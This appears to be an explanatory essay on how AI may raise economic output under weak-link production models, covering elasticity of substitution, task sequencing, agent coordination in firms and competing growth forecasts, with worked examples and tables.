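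The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, *s*, which measures how easily more output from one task can make up for less from another. When *s* is below 1, the scarce task limits total output. At *s* = 0.5, total output is the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs, which is 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, ten on each of ten tasks, and each worker produces one unit. Every task has an output of 10, so total output is also 10. AI then does five of the tasks for free, in unlimited amounts, so those tasks no longer limit total output.

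1. If the workers stay where they are, the average is (5 × 0 + 5 × 1/10) / 10 = 1/20, and total output rises to 20.
2. If the 50 workers AI has replaced move to the other five tasks, each of those has 20 workers. The average is (5 × 1/20) / 10 = 1/40, and total output rises to 40.

Output has quadrupled. More generally, if AI does a fraction *a* of the tasks for free, removing those weak links multiplies output by (1 − a)^(−s/(1 − s)). Moving the workers multiplies it by a further 1/(1 − a), because each remaining task now has that many times more people. Together these give

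new output / old output = (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − s)).

At *s* = 0.5, free AI on a tenth of tasks multiplies output by 1.23, on half by 4, and on nine tenths by 100. Merely doubling productivity on every task multiplies it by 2, which is as much as doing 29% of tasks for free. The same model gives these results when AI makes tasks cheaper without making them free, and workers move to where they add most:

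| Share of tasks AI improves | Ten times as productive | A hundred times as productive | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | Unlimited |

Moving right along a row of the table shows the economy as AI becomes more skilled in a field it can already handle, and moving down a column shows the economy as AI learns a new field. A tenfold improvement on 90% of tasks is worth more than unlimited skill on half of them.

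Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that automating the last tasks also raises output far more than automating the first. Raising the share of automated tasks from 10% to 20% increases output by 27%, while raising it from 80% to 90% quadruples output. Even if AI took over tasks at a steady pace, growth could stay modest for a long time and then speed up sharply. Small gains in today's productivity statistics are therefore weak evidence against large gains later.

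### Evidence for weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses *s* = 0.3, which makes the gains smaller. Doing half the tasks for free would then multiply output by 2.7, and doing nine tenths for free would multiply it by 27. The paper bases this value on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which it argues put an upper limit on *s*. A review of those estimates found an average of 0.3, though some recent studies find values of up to 0.7.

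They also note that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0% recently, even though firms use vastly more computing power. We would expect this when *s* is below 1, because the price of computing then falls faster than its use grows.

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much breadth mattered in the past by supposing that machines kept getting better at the tasks they did in 1950 but never took on new ones. In that case, the US private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. This is striking evidence for breadth, but it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks machines did in each decade. If automation actually spread at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, their method would no longer show that machines improved much faster than people, and the result depends on that difference.

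*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides a more direct example, from 718 software firms that adopted AI coding tools. Coding became more productive, but the firms' software output did not increase by as much. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and led to more revisions. Better coding would do little to remove that bottleneck unless it also made the code easier to review.

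### Whether workers can move

Jones and Tonetti also calculate that free, unlimited software would raise total US output by only about 2% at *s* = 0.5, because software makes up about 2% of output. They take cognitive work to be a third of the economy. If AI did all of it for free, output would rise by less than a fifth at *s* = 0.3.

These figures are small partly because nobody changes jobs in the calculation, as in step 1 of the example above. If AI does a third of tasks for free in the simple model and the displaced workers move to the rest, output rises by 78%. (The simple model ignores the buildings and machines that those workers would also need.)

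Narrow AI would therefore bring larger gains if people could use their skills in other jobs. Gathmann and Schönberg's estimates suggest they often cannot, at least at first. An accountant who becomes an electrician has to learn most of the new job, so for some years the true gain would probably lie between the two figures.

Weak links also affect where automation goes next. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that get better at a task as they accumulate data from it. When *s* is at most 1, investment favours the tasks with little data and automation keeps spreading. When tasks can easily replace one another, investment may flow to the tasks that already have the most data, and automation may stay confined to a few of them.

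If AI developers respond to the same incentives, weak links make narrow AI less valuable but also less likely to stay narrow. Work that AI cannot do becomes scarce and expensive, which gives labs more reason to build training for it. AI will broaden this way only if labs can build that training, and Patel doubts that they can for work that is not grindable.

### Jobs as chains of steps

The weak-link model accounts for how many tasks AI can do but not their order. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) models production as a sequence of steps, which firms group into tasks and jobs. Narrower jobs let workers specialise, but more people then have to coordinate.

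The order of the steps in a job matters because somebody has to hand work to the AI and check what comes back. Suppose a job has six steps of 20 minutes each and AI can do three of them. Each time AI takes over, a person spends ten minutes giving instructions and checking the result. If the three steps are next to each other, the job takes 70 minutes instead of 120. If they alternate with steps that only a person can do, it takes 90.

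In the alternating case, teaching AI the step between two it can already do would save 30 minutes, 20 from the step itself and 10 from a round of checking that is no longer needed. A model with gaps in its skill therefore saves less time than you would expect from its average score, and filling a gap can be worth more than improving the model at a step on either side.

*AI automates workflows not tasks* summarises the economists' test of this idea. They used GPT-5-mini to put the tasks of 872 occupations in order and compared the result with records of Claude use. The steps people gave to AI tended to be next to each other. But the average run of adjacent AI steps was 1.45 steps long, so more than half of the runs must have been single steps. Neighbouring steps also tend to be similar, which might explain some of the clustering even if checking took no effort.

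Splitting a job between a person and AI can also make the person's part harder. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) gives the example of someone who spends half their time writing code and half debugging it. If AI writes the code, and the person takes twice as long to debug code they did not write, AI saves no time. Automating the debugging as well would save all of the person's time.

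Demirer and colleagues treat jobs, skills and wages as fixed in the short run, so AI can only shorten individual steps. In the long run, firms can redraw jobs to group together the steps that AI performs. Some of the delay in AI's benefits would then come from this redesign, as in the productivity J-curve, even if models stopped improving.

### Competence and coordination

In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg, all at Google DeepMind, consider what would happen if AI agents could form their own firms. They distinguish competence (skill at particular tasks) from coordination (the ability to work well with others).

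Their example has six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers with the opposite scores. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills, which again corresponds to *s* = 0.5. For a coder alone, it is

2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8.

A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 4 at both would be more competent than any of these people working alone but less competent than the team. Breadth also matters within one worker. Raising a coder's coding score from 9 to 100 would increase competence only from 1.8 to 1.98, while raising their writing score from 1 to 2 would increase it to 3.3.

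Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. Larger firms can divide work more finely, but people spend more time in meetings and lose information in handovers. If *c* is the members' average coordination score, output per worker is highest when

number of workers = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1.

The coders and writers score 0.75, which makes the best firm size six. The best size rises to 34 at a score of 0.95 and to 174 at 0.99. At 1 or above, there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. Greater competence raises output at every size but does not change the best size.

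The two kinds of improvement can also displace workers differently. In one simulation, a firm employs people alongside AI. As AI's task skills rise from 3 to 3.4, the number of coders and writers falls gradually from 4.6 to zero. In another, AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination improves. All twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until its coordination score reaches about 0.85. At that point, firms made up only of AI undercut the human firms, and all twelve lose their jobs at once.

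When AI only matches the average person in both competence and coordination, the coders' and writers' pay drops from 4.15 to 2.90, but nobody loses a job. Imas therefore expects AI's effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment.

These scenarios use invented numbers, and Imas and colleagues do not present them as forecasts. But poor coordination could help explain why AI has changed the economy so little, even if models are broadly skilled and firms adopt them quickly. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 research in which multi-agent systems failed on 41–87% of tasks, and adding agents made performance 39–70% worse on sequential planning problems. Newer agents may coordinate better, but most common benchmarks would not detect this because they test one agent at a time.

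### Whether skill at AI research would be enough

AI research may be an exception to the rule that narrow skill brings limited gains, because an AI that was good at research might discover how to make models learn as readily as people do. Patel doubts that an AI could do this without already learning that way. He expects continual learning to improve in stages, and in December 2025 he wrote that human-level learning was perhaps another five to ten years away. He does not expect one lab to pull far ahead, because rivals would copy each advance.

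One answer to Patel is that researchers do not need the abilities they are trying to build, just as people designed aircraft without being able to fly. Much AI research is also grindable, because an agent can train a small model, score it and try again many times. OpenAI's estimates of its agents' success on its own research tasks rose considerably during 2026.

An automated researcher could also make AI broader without discovering a better way to learn, by making RL environments so much cheaper to build that labs could cover far more of the economy. It would still need people or records from each field to establish what good work looks like, and this is harder to do for a law firm than for a code repository.

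Research has weak links too. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports estimates by the economist Ben Jones and co-authors of how much research output could rise if AI did all the work that needs no physical activity. The increase could be as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, where physical experiments would limit output.

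If progress on continual learning sped up by the same factor of 15, Patel's five to ten years would shrink to four to eight months. But the estimate requires AI to do all the field's non-physical work, including choosing which problems to study, and METR found that models were poor at devising useful new evaluations of AI. Large experiments also need computing power, which faster thinking does not supply. The argument for a narrow route to broad capability therefore depends on whether AI research is a narrow skill or needs much of the judgement that models lack elsewhere.

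### The assumption behind each forecast

Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ enormously, and *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to weak links. The pace of automation also matters. Jones and Tonetti keep *s* at 0.3 in both of their main simulations, in which automation and research speed each other up. The results differ because machines improve at a different rate in each simulation.

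| Forecast | Result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity 0.66% higher after ten years | Firms use AI profitably on few tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti, slower case | Economic growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 | Machines keep improving at their average pace since 1950 |
| Jones and Tonetti, faster case | Growth of 9.6% a year by 2040 | Machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry |

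Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation earlier than Jones does. METR's time horizons support a fast pace in software, but in the weak-link model, growth that fast requires a similar pace in the work where AI is weakest.

The forecasts for the very long run depend on whether there is still essential work that only people can do. Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which the economy could grow without. People might always prefer human actors, for example, but a shortage of actors would not stop factories or laboratories from expanding. If AI could do all bottleneck work, output would grow with the supply of computing power, even if people still did some supplementary work.

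If AI could never do some bottleneck work, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people got better at it. In Jones and Tonetti's slower case, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether 3% of tasks stay out of AI's reach forever or AI eventually does them all. Growth statistics from the next few decades might therefore give little evidence of which will happen.
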